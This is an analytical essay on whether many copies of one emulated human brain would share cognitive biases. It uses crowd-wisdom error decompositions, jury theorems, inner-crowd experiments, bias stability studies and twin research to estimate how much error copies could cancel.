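# Shared Cognitive Biases in Many Copies of One Emulated Person

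## Brain emulation, copying and the argument about shared bias

Whole brain emulation is the idea of running a particular person's brain as software. A laboratory would map the brain in fine detail, then build and run a computer model that reproduces its workings. If the model were good enough, it would remember, decide and speak as that person does. Nobody has done this for a human being, but economists, philosophers and people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have written about it for decades, partly because software, unlike a brain, can be copied by anyone who has the file.

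Ten thousand different advisers make different mistakes, some of which offset one another, but ten thousand copies of one adviser begin with the same mistakes. The copies may therefore be worse at noticing their errors, and teaching them better habits might not fully fix the problem. Whether this is true depends on facts about human error that have little to do with computers.

### What an emulation is

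*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, following Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 definition. A simulation reproduces a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation reproduces them by implementing the same internal causes at a chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a large language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and repeat the diarist's opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

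People seldom write down their biases, mostly because they do not know about them. A model trained only on a person's diary would pick up whatever errors show in the text. An emulation would copy the mechanisms that produce those errors, so it would make the same kinds of errors as the person, even on questions the person never faced.

An *emulation* is a software model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. The *original* is the person whose brain was scanned to make the emulation. A *copy* is one running instance of the emulation. Copies begin identical but may diverge as they have different experiences. A *saved state* is a snapshot of an emulation from which an operator can start or restart any number of copies.

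Progress towards brain emulation has come only in small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues describe models of a roundworm that reproduce basic behaviours and models of the fruit fly's brain that predict some of its responses in feeding and grooming. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to the connections between neurons is about one cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole. Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) reminded readers that "we have not uploaded flies" either, after a new fly wiring diagram set off a run of playful demonstrations.

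### Why anyone would copy one person many times

Employers would have an economic reason to run many copies of one person. In an ordinary labour market, the best surgeon can perform only so many operations, so hospitals hire the next best for the rest. Copying an emulation removes that limit. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines an employer who pays once to train an emulation (an "em", in his word) for a job and then copies it a million times. A copy of the best worker needs about the same hardware as a copy of a mediocre one running at the same speed, so the employer has little reason to run the mediocre one.

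Hanson calls the set of all copies of one original a clan, and he expects most wages to go to the 1000 most productive clans. Compared with people today, their members would be about as elite as billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. He also expects competition among emulations to push almost all wages down to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware. With margins that thin, small differences in productivity would determine who gets copied. He bases these forecasts on standard economics, assuming that emulations are cheap and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated. Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could restrict copying, but he thinks it would require surveillance that is hard to manage.

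Another reason is that any worker is sharper at some hours than at others. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how an employer could use this. The employer saves the emulation's state regularly and finds the saved state at which it was most productive. For each short task, the employer starts a copy from that state, deletes it when the task is done, and gives the computing power to a fresh copy from the same state. For a longer job, the emulation learns the material first, and the employer then takes a new snapshot and assigns the subtasks to copies of it. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour.

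This requires deleting enormous numbers of short-lived copies, and most people would object to being one of them. Shulman therefore expects economic pressure to favour what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Hanson describes a similar kind of copy, the "spur", which begins work in the morning and ends or retires by the end of the day. In his scenario, spurs do most of the work, cutting costs by a factor of two or three but losing the chance to learn from what they do.

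If the scheme worked as its inventors describe, I think most of the trouble with bias would begin with that exchange, even though it looks like a staffing detail.

Shulman relies on restarts to keep copies the same. Copies of a saved emulation start with the same motives, loyalties and dispositions, and deleting them after a limited time stops them from drifting apart. He imagines a ruler who staffs an ideologically uniform army, bureaucracy and police force with copies of a few saved states, perhaps with one such copy for every other resident. But restarts also erase what copies learn about their own mistakes. If a copy discovers that it has been trusting its own forecasts too much and is then deleted, its replacement has to make the discovery again, unless somebody has kept the wiser copy or passed on what it learned.

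### The safety case, and what comes with it

Some people who worry about AI have hoped that emulations would arrive before other powerful machines. Sandberg (2011) outlined the reasoning in *Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?*, a mailing-list message. Whoever designs an artificial mind from scratch has to find a motivation that stays safe in unforeseen situations and then implement it correctly. Sandberg thought the first task was much harder than most people had supposed. An emulation avoids it because a copied person already has human values, so nobody has to write them down. Those values are messy and unreliable, but they are familiar, and societies already have many ways to keep unreliable people working together. Sandberg also expected emulations to improve slowly enough that no single agent would be likely to dominate.

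This case rests partly on the values and partly on the surrounding society. Copying doesn't change the values, but society's methods for managing unreliable people developed among people who were unreliable in different ways. Sandberg saw a possible problem here. He added a caveat about massive numbers of copies of single individuals and said its importance would depend on the technology.

The values themselves are also open to doubt. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that draws on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), includes the objection that humans can be untrustworthy, selfish and cruel. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the same part of Bostrom's book, raises the broader question of whether human nature is a desirable template at all.

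Both objections concern what people want. Bias is a different problem, because someone with excellent values can still serve them badly. People would also usually disown their biases. Hardly anyone, on reflection, would defend being 90 per cent sure of things that turn out false one time in three, though a selfish man might defend his selfishness. An emulation would preserve such habits along with the person's kindness and skill, and there may be no way to leave them out. Hanson assumes that brains will remain too poorly understood for anyone to reorganise an emulation usefully, beyond a limited set of tweaks.

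A *cognitive bias* is a systematic tendency to err in a particular direction when making judgements, relative to a stated standard. Errors that go sometimes one way and sometimes the other are not biases. The definition needs a standard because a judgement can be too high or too favourable only in comparison with something. Three biases will serve as test cases.

- Overconfidence is being surer of one's judgements than one's record of being right warrants.
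- Motivated reasoning is handling evidence so as to reach the conclusion one wants, for instance by looking for flaws only in unwelcome findings.
- Scope insensitivity is letting the size of a problem make too little difference to one's response, as when someone would give about as much to save a thousand lives as to save a hundred thousand.

### The argument in steps

The worry about copies can now take a form that is easier to test.

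1. Copies share their original's biases.
2. Shared errors do not cancel.
3. Human institutions depend on such cancelling.
4. Training reduces biases only weakly.

Therefore a population of copies is less able to correct itself than a population of different people.

Parts of this argument have appeared in print, but none of the writers named so far makes the whole argument. Hanson comes close to premise 1 when he writes that an em has the same mental habits as its human. Shulman also comes close when he discusses shared dispositions, although he is thinking of loyalty and considers the sharing an advantage.

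A real emulation might be imperfect and so not have quite the original's biases, but its copies could still agree with one another because they would all run on the same flawed model. The argument depends on that agreement, not on an exact match with the original. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 post, the rules by which neurons change as a person learns are probably sensitive to molecular detail, and an emulation with slightly wrong rules might resemble the original after long exposure to a drug, recognisable but altered in personality and in how it learns.

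The closest match to premises 2 and 3 is an argument about AI systems. Gradient Institute (2026), in an explainer on the risks of using many AI agents together, describes "monoculture collapse", in which agents that run on the same underlying model, or on models with similar training, tend to share blind spots. A reviewer agent may therefore miss exactly what the first agent missed, and adding more reviewers does not help. This point about shared errors applies fairly easily to copies of a person. It gives weaker support to the claim about human institutions, because showing that courts or scientific journals depend on differences between people requires evidence about courts and journals. These institutions may well have other protections, such as rules of evidence, that would also work among copies.

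Different people also share errors, so the claim that shared errors do not cancel applies to them as well as to copies. If nearly everyone neglects scope, a crowd of strangers will neglect it too, and copying one of them makes that part of the problem no worse. Copying does prevent errors peculiar to one person from being cancelled by other people's errors. The size of this loss depends on how much of human error is peculiar to individuals, and there is no reason to expect that share to be the same for all three biases.

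Premise 4 comes from experimental psychology, whose subjects have been ordinary people with one life each. It answers the objection that the copies could learn to do better. Shulman gives a reason to doubt that the results from humans settle the matter, because experimenters could try teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies and keep what worked. Even if training does prove weak, an employer might choose a less biased original, give copies different information, or redesign the task so that the bias does less harm. The four premises don't cover these other remedies, so the conclusion holds only if other things are equal.

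The conclusion also concerns error correction, not accuracy. Copies of an exceptionally good forecaster could make fewer errors than a mixed group of average forecasters and still be worse at finding the errors that remained. That trade-off would be worthwhile for some purposes, but a bad one where a single undetected mistake could do lasting harm.

The extent of shared bias also depends on how many different people are copied. Hanson's economy has a thousand leading clans, each copied from a different person, and he expects work teams to seek out diverse thinking styles. He also expects the market to select for people who are smart, gritty, conscientious and inclined to overwork, so the clans would be alike in those ways, but members of different clans could still catch some of one another's mistakes. In Shulman's police force, one saved state might fill every post, so an officer who asked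 a colleague for a second opinion would be asking someone who had been the same person until that morning and would probably share the same biases.

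## Why shared errors do not average out

A second opinion helps most when the second adviser makes different mistakes from the first. Francis Galton gave the classic demonstration in 1906, when he collected all 800 tickets from a competition at an English livestock show to guess the weight of an ox after slaughter. The true weight was 1,198 pounds, and the average guess was 1,197 because the guesses that were too high offset those that were too low.

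Guesses that are too high do not necessarily balance those that are too low. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) analyses competitions in which visitors to a Dutch casino chain guessed the number of objects in a transparent container. In 2015 the container held 22,186 casino chips, and the closest guess would win €100,000. More than 162,000 people entered. The geometric mean of their guesses, which suits guesses that differ by multiples, was 41,278, or 86 per cent too high. The ordinary average was above 224,000. The geometric mean was more accurate than only about half of the individual guesses, and another hundred thousand guesses from the same public would probably have changed it very little.

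### Three parts of an error

An error here is the estimate minus the truth. van Dolder and van den Assem write the error of person i on occasion j as a sum of three parts:

error = μ + uᵢ + vᵢⱼ

The *common bias*, μ, is the same for everybody. The *personal bias*, uᵢ, stays with person i across occasions and averages to zero across people. The *noise*, vᵢⱼ, changes each time the person answers and also averages to zero. The variance of personal bias, τ², measures how much people differ from one another in lasting ways. The variance of noise, σ², measures how much one person's answers differ between occasions.

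Suppose a firm asks people how many weeks a job will take, and on average they guess one week too few, so μ is −1. Maria tends to guess half a week lower than average, so her u is −0.5. On a bad Monday she guesses another week lower, for a total error of −2.5 weeks. If someone scans her that evening, every copy will inherit the −1 and the −0.5. Whether the copies also inherit Monday's extra −1 depends on how the operator starts them.

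A bias is common only relative to some population. Ten engineers at one firm may share a habit that outsiders lack. If the firm consults nobody else, the habit behaves like common bias, although a wider crowd would cancel some of it. Below, the population is people in general. Common bias can also change direction from question to question, as it did at the casino, where the crowds of 2013 and 2014 guessed 19 and 32 per cent too low.

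### What averaging removes

Take one estimate from each of T different people and average them. Every estimate contains μ, so the average contains all of μ. The personal biases and the noise differ from person to person, and the average of T independent quantities has only 1/T of the variance of a single one. Squaring the error makes guesses that are too high and too low count alike. Because the parts vary independently, the products between them average to zero and their squares simply add. The expected squared error for T different people is therefore

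μ² + (τ² + σ²)/T

Now take t judgements by one person, or one judgement from each of t copies whose noise is independent. The same u appears in every judgement, so averaging leaves it alone and shrinks only the noise:

μ² + τ² + σ²/t

The second formula is an average over all the people who might have been the original. For one particular original, the expected squared error is (μ + uᵢ)² + σ²/t. In the firm's case, a personal bias of +1 week exactly offsets the common bias, so a thousand copies of someone with that bias would have no lasting error and would estimate this kind of job very accurately. Copies of someone with a personal bias of −1 week would keep guessing two weeks too few. The formula with τ² applies when the operator does not know the original's personal bias.

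Let μ² be 1, τ² be 2 and σ² be 1.

| Source of the estimate | Calculation | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One person, once | 1 + 2 + 1 | 4 |
| A thousand copies with independent noise | 1 + 2 + 1/1000 | 3.001 |
| Two strangers | 1 + 3/2 | 2.5 |
| Ten strangers | 1 + 3/10 | 1.3 |
| A thousand strangers | 1 + 3/1000 | 1.003 |

With these numbers, two strangers do better than a thousand copies. van Dolder and van den Assem let t go to infinity and set the two formulas equal, which shows that unlimited judgements from one person are as accurate as single judgements from 1 + σ²/τ² different people, or 1.5 people here. But the numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If τ² were 0.1 and σ² were 2.9, unlimited copies would match thirty strangers, and shared errors would be much less of a concern. The two variances have to be measured, and they can differ from one task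 to another.

The figure of 3.001 also assumes that each copy has its own noise. Software that starts from the same state and receives the same input will ordinarily produce the same output. An operator who starts a thousand copies from one saved state and asks them all an identically worded question may get the same answer a thousand times, including any error caused by a bad day. The noise then behaves like personal bias and the expected squared error stays at 4, so a thousand copies are no more accurate than one. If the copies shared half of the noise variance, the figure would be about 3.5. The employer in Shulman's example, who keeps restarting an emulation from its most productive moment, would give every copy whatever errors were present at that moment. Small differences in wording, timing or recent experience might make the copies' noise independent again, but if the personal bias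 doesn't change, they can't reduce the expected squared error below 3.

### Disagreement and accuracy

There is a version of this arithmetic that needs no assumptions about where errors come from. The diversity prediction theorem is an identity that holds for any set of numerical estimates:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their estimates

Suppose the true figure is 100 and three advisers estimate 80, 110 and 140. Their squared errors are 400, 100 and 1,600, which average 700. The average of their estimates is 110, which has a squared error of only 100. The difference of 600 is the variance of the three estimates. Three identical copies of one adviser give the same estimate, so their variance is zero and the group's squared error is the same as each member's: 400, 100 or 1,600, depending on whom the operator copied.

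Under the theorem, more disagreement does not always make the average more accurate, because an adviser who guesses wildly increases the average individual error as well as the variance. If the third adviser had answered 200 instead of 140, the estimates would have been more diverse, but the average would have risen to 130, with a squared error of 900. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) cites a 1978 analysis by the psychologist Robin Hogarth in which the performance of an average depends on both the panel's expertise and the independence of its members' errors. A panel of less expert but independent judges can outperform a more expert panel whose errors are correlated, if the difference in expertise is not too large.

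### How many independent judges the copies are worth

It is sometimes handier to express the loss as a head count. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of sources with related errors is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and they called the upper bounds on precision "remarkably low". The formula is simplest when every pair of judges has the same error correlation, ρ, which is 0 when their errors are unrelated and 1 when they always err together in proportion. N such judges are then worth

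N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent judges, as *Why Are Experts Correlated?* restates the result. As N grows, this number approaches 1/ρ and never passes it. With ρ at 0.8, two judges are worth 1.11 independent ones and ten are worth 1.22, and no number of judges is worth more than 1.25. With ρ at 0.5 the ceiling is 2. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same ceiling for panels of AI judges, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a panel of nine whose average correlation of 0.39 made them worth 2.18 independent judges.

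For copies of a randomly chosen person, ρ follows from the three parts of an error, though μ can be left aside for now. Two copies share the personal bias and, at best, have separate noise, so the shared fraction of their variance is τ²/(τ² + σ²). In the worked example, this is two thirds, which limits the effective number of judges to 1.5. This matches the earlier figure because 1/ρ equals 1 + σ²/τ². If the copies also share their noise, ρ is 1 and the effective number of judges is 1, however many copies the operator runs.

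The head count leaves out μ, so it reflects only the errors on which people differ. A thousand strangers whose personal biases and noise are unrelated count as a thousand independent judges, but their average still contains the whole common bias. The casino had many visitors, most of whom had probably never met, but their combined estimate of the chips was still far too high.

### Yes-or-no questions

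Many judgements cannot be averaged. A jury, for example, must find a defendant either guilty or not guilty. Groups usually settle such questions by voting, and the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published the basic result about voting in 1785. His jury theorem assumes that each voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that voters err independently. Under these assumptions, the probability that a majority is right rises towards certainty as the group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties). Eleven independent voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time produce a correct majority about 75 per cent of the time.

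For large groups, the theorem predicts implausibly high accuracy. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that 100,000 voters who are each right only 51 per cent of the time would have a wrong majority less than once in a billion decisions. Real electorates are far less reliable, and Dietrich and Spiekermann blame the independence condition.

Voters are independent if learning that one is wrong gives you no evidence about whether another is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that preventing voters from influencing one another is not enough to make them independent, because common causes can affect people who never communicate. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks a panel of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and stops them from conferring. The economists may still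 all be wrong if they read the same misleading bank accounts, rely on the same faulty theory, or even get a headache from the same weather. Copies of one person would share all of these causes, as well as the memory, training and temperament that each economist has separately. The encyclopedia notes that in a group with no diversity at all, judgements coincide.

Dietrich and Spiekermann replace Condorcet's condition with a weaker one. They assume only that votes are independent once the whole problem, including every common cause, is held fixed. A problem is easy if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and difficult if the evidence or the voters' shared assumptions mislead most of them. By the law of large numbers, the majority in a very large group is almost always right on easy problems and almost always wrong on difficult ones. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy therefore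 approaches the proportion of easy problems, plus half the proportion on which each voter is as likely to be right as wrong. If 80 per cent of problems are easy and 20 per cent difficult, the limit is 80 per cent.

This result applies well to copies. Suppose one mind is right 90 per cent of the time on 60 per cent of questions, and only 15 per cent of the time on the rest. A single copy is then right on 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 of all questions, which is 60 per cent. Even if the copies' noise is independent, which is the best case, a majority vote among a very large number of them will be right on nearly all of the first group and wrong on nearly all of the second, so it is also right on 60 per cent. A majority vote among three copies is right on nearly 61 per cent, and adding more copies brings the figure back down.

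The vote makes the answer look more certain. On a question from the second group, about 850 of every thousand copies will vote for the wrong answer, and anyone who assumed the copies voted independently would consider that margin conclusive.

Suppose a group of strangers answers the same questions. Each stranger is also strong on 60 per cent of questions and weak on 40 per cent, with the same accuracy as before, but different people have different weak spots. On any one question, a randomly chosen stranger is then right with probability 0.6, independently of the others, so Condorcet's theorem applies. The majority of eleven strangers is right about 75 per cent of the time, and the majority of a very large number is almost always right. If the strangers are all weak on the same 40 per cent of questions, their majority is right on 60 per cent, the same as the copies' majority. In both cases,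 each stranger is individually as accurate as each copy.

A correlation coefficient does not fully determine how a vote will turn out. According to the review *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), the economist Serguei Kaniovski showed that groups with the same correlation between every pair of voters can have majorities that differ greatly in accuracy. In earlier work, Kaniovski (2008) found a family of cases in which correlation makes no difference. The head count 1/ρ is therefore only a rule of thumb for votes. *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?* (2013) derives it for large groups through an admittedly "abusive" use of the central limit theorem, though the conclusion seems reasonable where the correlation is low. Other models give a firmer limit. Suppose each member of a committee is right 80 per cent of the time and the members' underlying tendencies correlate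 at 0.8. Under the formula in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), the majority is wrong about 17 per cent of the time even if the committee is infinitely large, compared with 20 per cent for a single member.

Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves that a large population can converge on the right answer despite considerable correlation if the voting rule is suitable and the average covariance between voters becomes small as the population grows. A city could meet this covariance condition if each resident thought like a few neighbours and unlike most other people. A growing population of copies would not normally meet it, because each new copy is as strongly correlated with all the others as the last one was.

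### What copying gives up

In the worked example, a thousand strangers have an expected squared error of 1.003, and a thousand copies have 3.001. Almost all of the difference of about 2 comes from personal bias, which averages out across strangers but not across copies. Common bias contributes 1 to both figures, because averaging over more people does not remove it. If μ² were 2 and τ² were 1, the copies' error would still be 3.001, but the strangers' would rise to 2.002, so the gap would be about half as large. If everyone had a bias to exactly the same degree, τ² would be zero, and a thousand copies with independent noise would do as well as a thousand strangers.

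## How alike the errors of one person's copies would be

The disadvantage of using copies depends on how large personal bias is compared with noise. No copies of a person exist to measure, so the nearest evidence comes from people who answer the same question twice, people who take the same tests years apart, and identical twins. None is quite like a set of copies. For example, someone who answers a second time may remember the first answer, and twins have separate memories.

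### Asking the same person twice

In 2008 the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people eight questions with percentages for answers, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States. Without warning, they then asked for a second, different guess to each question, some people immediately and others three weeks later. In both groups, the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. Mind Hacks' *Average guesses to hit the mark* (2008) reports a gain of 6.5 per cent for immediate second guesses and 16 per cent after three weeks, with wide margins of uncertainty (2.5 to 10.4 per cent and 11.6 to 20.4 per cent).

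Psychologists use the term *inner crowd* for several judgements of one question by the same person, combined as if they came from several people. An inner crowd resembles a group of copies, and the result after three weeks suggests that asking the same person again later is slightly like asking someone else.

Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated Vul and Pashler's experiment with psychology students in Leuven, after publicly registering their plan. They tested 471 students immediately and 140 after three weeks. Averaging helped again, but they call the evidence on delay mixed. Measured against the first guess, as Vul and Pashler had done, averaging reduced the mean squared error by almost the same amount in both groups, 48 points in the immediate group and 50 in the delayed group. Measured against the second guess, the reduction was larger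 after the delay, at 121 points compared with 73. However, Steegen and colleagues had not planned that second comparison, and when they tried it on Vul and Pashler's data the difference was not significant.

For copies, the distance between a person's two guesses matters more than which of them the average beats. This distance can be calculated from the published errors using the diversity prediction theorem. With two guesses, the average squared error exceeds the squared error of their average by the square of half the distance between them. In Leuven, the typical distance was about 16 percentage points when the second guess was immediate and 19 when it was delayed. In the original experiment, it was 19 and 23. The guesses were somewhat further apart after a delay in both experiments, but waiting may not be the only reason, because Steegen and colleagues tested one group in a laboratory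 and the other online.

The same data give a rough idea of how much of the error was noise. Averaging two guesses removes half the noise and leaves everything else. In these four groups, the squared error of the average was 10 to 22 per cent lower than the mean squared error of the two single guesses, so noise made up roughly 20 to 45 per cent of the squared error in a single guess. The rest was error that the same person would probably make again. Even these figures may overstate the noise, because the experimenters asked for a *different* second answer, which discouraged people from repeating the first, whereas an operator polling a thousand copies would not normally ask them to disagree with one another.

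On some tasks, the differences between people's errors are almost all noise. In the 1930s the psychologist J. R. Stroop asked people to rank identical-looking weights, and some of them came back to do it up to 50 times. *Harnessing the wisdom of the inner crowd* reports that averaging one person's rankings improved them as much as averaging rankings from different people. Nobody could remember an earlier ranking because the weights looked the same, and the causes of each person's errors apparently changed from one session to the next. A thousand copies with independent noise would probably do as well as a thousand strangers on such a task.

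In the other comparisons that Herzog and Hertwig review, unlike Stroop's, averaging guesses from different people improves accuracy more than averaging the same number of guesses from one person. The one study they found of confidence judgements showed no benefit from asking the same person again. They also report that people with smaller working memories gain more from averaging their own guesses, probably because each guess draws on a smaller sample of what they know. Hanson expects employers to copy unusually clever people. If those people also have large working memories, their copies may repeat one another's errors more than we would expect from these experiments.

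### How many strangers one person is worth

The Dutch casino competitions provide much more data, with almost 1.2 million guesses over three years. About 60,000 players each year guessed more than once. Van Dolder and van den Assem used these players' guesses to calculate what they call T*, the number of different people whose average guess would be as accurate as the average of several guesses by one person. If T* is 1.5, the average of one person's guesses is more accurate than a single guess by someone else, but less accurate than the average of guesses by two different people.

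Some of the improvement in the raw data came from learning. Players' later guesses were more accurate than their earlier ones, perhaps because they found a better method or talked to other visitors. To separate learning from the cancelling of errors, van Dolder and van den Assem averaged each player's guesses in random order and used all the guesses, not just the first ones, to represent the strangers. This changed the range of T* for unlimited guesses from 1.59–2.06 to 1.46–1.57.

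| Guesses from one person, with learning removed | Strangers needed to match them (T*) |
|---|---|
| Five | 1.34 to 1.41 |
| Ten | 1.43 to 1.49 |
| Unlimited | 1.46 to 1.57 |
| Unlimited, typically more than six days apart | 1.65 to 1.75 |
| Unlimited, with the full benefit of delay | 1.75 to 1.99 |

The last two rows are based on how the correlation between a player's guesses changed with the time between them. The correlation was more than 0.8 for guesses entered at the same time and about 0.5 for guesses several weeks apart. Van Dolder and van den Assem fitted a model in which part of the similarity between one person's guesses fades with time, and found that this part halved about every eight days. The final row assumes that it fades completely. Even then, the average of any number of guesses by one person would not be quite as accurate as the average of two strangers' guesses.

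For unlimited guesses, T* equals 1 + σ²/τ², so the table also gives the ratio of the two variances. The range of 1.46 to 1.57 means that personal bias had about twice the variance of noise. With the full benefit of delay, the variance of personal bias was between equal to that of noise and a third larger. The invented numbers in the earlier example (τ² = 2 and σ² = 1) are about right for people guessing how many objects are in a container, at least over short periods.

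The correlation of 0.8 is harder to apply to copies. Players could enter up to five guesses at once, and only the closest guess won, so anyone with several entries had a reason to spread them out. Their honest best guesses might have been more alike. But a player making a second guess could also remember the first and stay close to it. Two copies started from the same saved state would not remember each other's answers, but they would share their mood, recent thoughts and whatever they had noticed about the container. For fresh copies, 0.8 is probably too low, though we can't tell from the casino data by how much.

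The figure for guesses made several weeks apart is a better guide to copies that have spent some time apart. It is still imperfect, because the players chose when to guess again, and those who came back after a month may have differed from those who came back the next day. Everyone had also looked at the same container. Van Dolder and van den Assem expect people to differ in more ways when they bring different knowledge to a question, which would increase the advantage of a crowd of strangers over an inner crowd.

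### What practice does to the noise

Employers would want to copy someone who is good at the job, and two online experiments published in 2021 suggest that skill makes a person's repeated answers to the same question more alike. In the first, 63 people saw between 50 and 100 asterisks on a screen for two seconds and estimated the number. Each person made 60 estimates, ten for each of six quantities. Averaging one person's estimates of the same quantity improved accuracy, and averaging estimates from different people improved it more.

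In the second experiment, 62 new participants first did twelve practice rounds in which they learned the right answer after each estimate. Practice cut the squared error of their first estimates to about a fifth of that in the first experiment. But averaging one person's estimates no longer helped, because the estimates had become so similar. Averaging across different people still helped, so the trained participants must have kept some personal biases.

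Twelve rounds with asterisks are very different from ten years in a profession, and the experimenters were cautious about applying the result to real experts. If it does apply, the errors of a trained specialist's copies would be smaller and more alike than those of an untrained person's copies, so the specialist's copies would gain less from pooling their answers. The casino's T*, which comes from people with no special skill, would then overstate that gain.

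### The same tests three years later

A tendency such as overconfidence might be more or less stable than the numerical errors a person makes when guessing about casino chips and asterisks. Stango and Zinman (2020), in *Behavioral Biases are Temporally Stable*, tested 845 American adults for 25 biases in 2014 and again in 2017. The biases included three kinds of overconfidence and mistakes about probability, compound interest and the value of waiting for a reward, but not motivated reasoning or scope insensitivity.

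As a group, the participants hardly changed. On average, 43 per cent showed a given bias in the first round and 42 per cent in the second, and no bias changed in frequency by more than seven percentage points. Individuals were less consistent, with an average of 73 per cent in the same category, biased or unbiased, both times.

That 73 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because chance alone could produce a high figure. If 6 per cent of people show a bias each time, and who they are is random, 89 per cent will stay in the same category, nearly all of them unbiased both times. A better test is whether the people who were most biased in 2014 were also the most biased in 2017. The average correlation between the two years was only 0.33, ranging from 0.02 to 0.59 across the 25 biases.

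A low correlation can mean that people changed or that the test was poor. Suppose Maria misreads a question in 2014 and appears wildly overconfident, then reads it properly in 2017 and appears sensible. Her score has changed a lot, but her overconfidence may not have changed at all. Random slips like this pull the measured correlation below the true one. If half the variation in scores comes from slips, a perfectly stable bias will show a correlation of 0.5.

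Stango and Zinman corrected for this using the fact that biases tend to occur together. A person's other biases help to predict how overconfident that person is, but should not predict whether they misread one question about confidence. Stango and Zinman therefore used instrumental variables to estimate stability from the part of each bias that the other biases predict. This raised the average correlation from 0.33 to about 0.80. For 14 of the 25 biases, the corrected estimate was compatible with no change.

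The corrected figure of 0.80 may be too high. It measures the stability of what the biases have in common, so it overstates the stability of each bias as a whole if each also has a part of its own that changes more. Stango and Zinman argue that the most plausible ways in which slips might be related across tests would make the corrected figure too low. They also found that measures of cognitive skill, personality, patience and demographics explained little of the variation in most biases. This makes it less likely that the correction merely picks up something like intelligence, but it doesn't rule out some other shared and unusually stable component.

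Whether to use the uncorrected or corrected correlation depends on the purpose of the copies. If each copy will give a single quick answer, the uncorrected figure of 0.33 is more relevant, because some of what Stango and Zinman treat as measurement error is useful noise. A copy that misreads a question is making a real mistake, and other copies may not make it. But the uncorrected figure also reflects the crudeness of short survey questions, which has nothing to do with how people think. If the operator wants to know whether the copies will still be overconfident in the same way after three years, the corrected figure is the better guide.

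A copied person would probably pass several lasting biases on to the copies. Stango and Zinman's *We are all Behavioral, More or Less* (2020) reports that most consumers show more than one bias.

### Identical twins

Identical twins have the same genes and usually grow up in the same home, but they have separate experiences from the start. Researchers compare them with fraternal twins, who share half their genes on average. If home life makes both kinds of twins equally alike, any extra resemblance between identical twins must come from their genes.

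Cesarini, Johannesson and colleagues (2009), in *Heritability of Overconfidence*, used this method with 460 pairs of Swedish twins. The twins took a 20-minute test of cognitive ability and estimated how they ranked. Cesarini and colleagues measured overconfidence as the difference between estimated and actual rank. Genes accounted for about 34 per cent of the variation in this measure, or 16 per cent after an adjustment for test performance. The adjustment matters because people at the very top cannot rank themselves too high. In related work, the same group attributed around 20 per cent of the variation in risk-taking to genes.

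*Heritability of different measures of overconfidence* (Tymula, 2025) describes a larger study of 1,120 Australian twins that separated two kinds of overconfidence. The twins tried to solve ten puzzles, then estimated how many they had got right and where they ranked out of 100. On average, they underestimated their scores by about half a puzzle but placed themselves 13 ranks too high. The two errors were only weakly correlated (0.20). An original could easily overrate her rank while underrating her score, and her copies would then start with both biases.

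After adjustment for performance, the genetic share was 19 per cent for errors about scores and 17 per cent for errors about rank. For copies, though, the total resemblance between identical twins matters more than the genetic share. In the Australian study, identical twins' errors correlated at 0.11 for scores and 0.31 for rank. For fraternal twins, the correlations were −0.02 and 0.11.

These correlations set a lower bound for fresh copies. Two fresh copies share everything that makes identical twins alike, plus decades of individual experience, including the same teachers, jobs, failures and compliments. If they take the same test under the same conditions, and their noise is as independent as that of twins, their errors should be at least as strongly correlated as those of twins. The bound could be slightly too high if adult twins influence each other's opinion of themselves, but this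 is unlikely to matter because copies have so much more in common.

It may also be far below the true value. In Tymula's study, most of the variation comes from factors specific to the individual, which include lasting effects of experience and noise on the day of the test. Copies would share the lasting effects but might not share the noise. To separate the two, researchers would need to test the same twins more than once. Suppose they did this for errors about rank and found that a person's results on two occasions correlated at 0.6 (an invented figure). Then 31 per cent of the variation would be common to identical twins, another 29 per cent would come from lasting effects specific to the individual, and 40 per cent would be noise. Copies that had just begun to differ would correlate at about 0.6, roughly twice the figure for twins.

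### How quickly copies would drift apart

Copies that receive different inputs could stop sharing some errors almost immediately. A lapse of attention or a misread number in one copy need not occur in the others. For tasks like Stroop's weight-judging task, an operator may need no more independence than this.

Errors that depend on mood, recent reading or the first approach that came to mind would take longer to diverge. The casino data suggest weeks, but two copies should drift apart faster than one person drifts away from an earlier guess, because both copies are changing. If their experiences are unrelated and the temporary part of their error fades at a steady rate, the amount they share will halve every four days, instead of every eight as it does for one person. After two weeks apart, less than a tenth of it will be left.

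This estimate is rough. Some of the fading at the casino may have come from players forgetting their first guess, and two copies would have such a guess to forget only if the original had made it before the scan. Copies doing the same work in the same office would also stay alike for longer, because their experiences would be related. The relevant days are days of experience, so emulations running a thousand times faster than a human brain would live through four of them in about six minutes.

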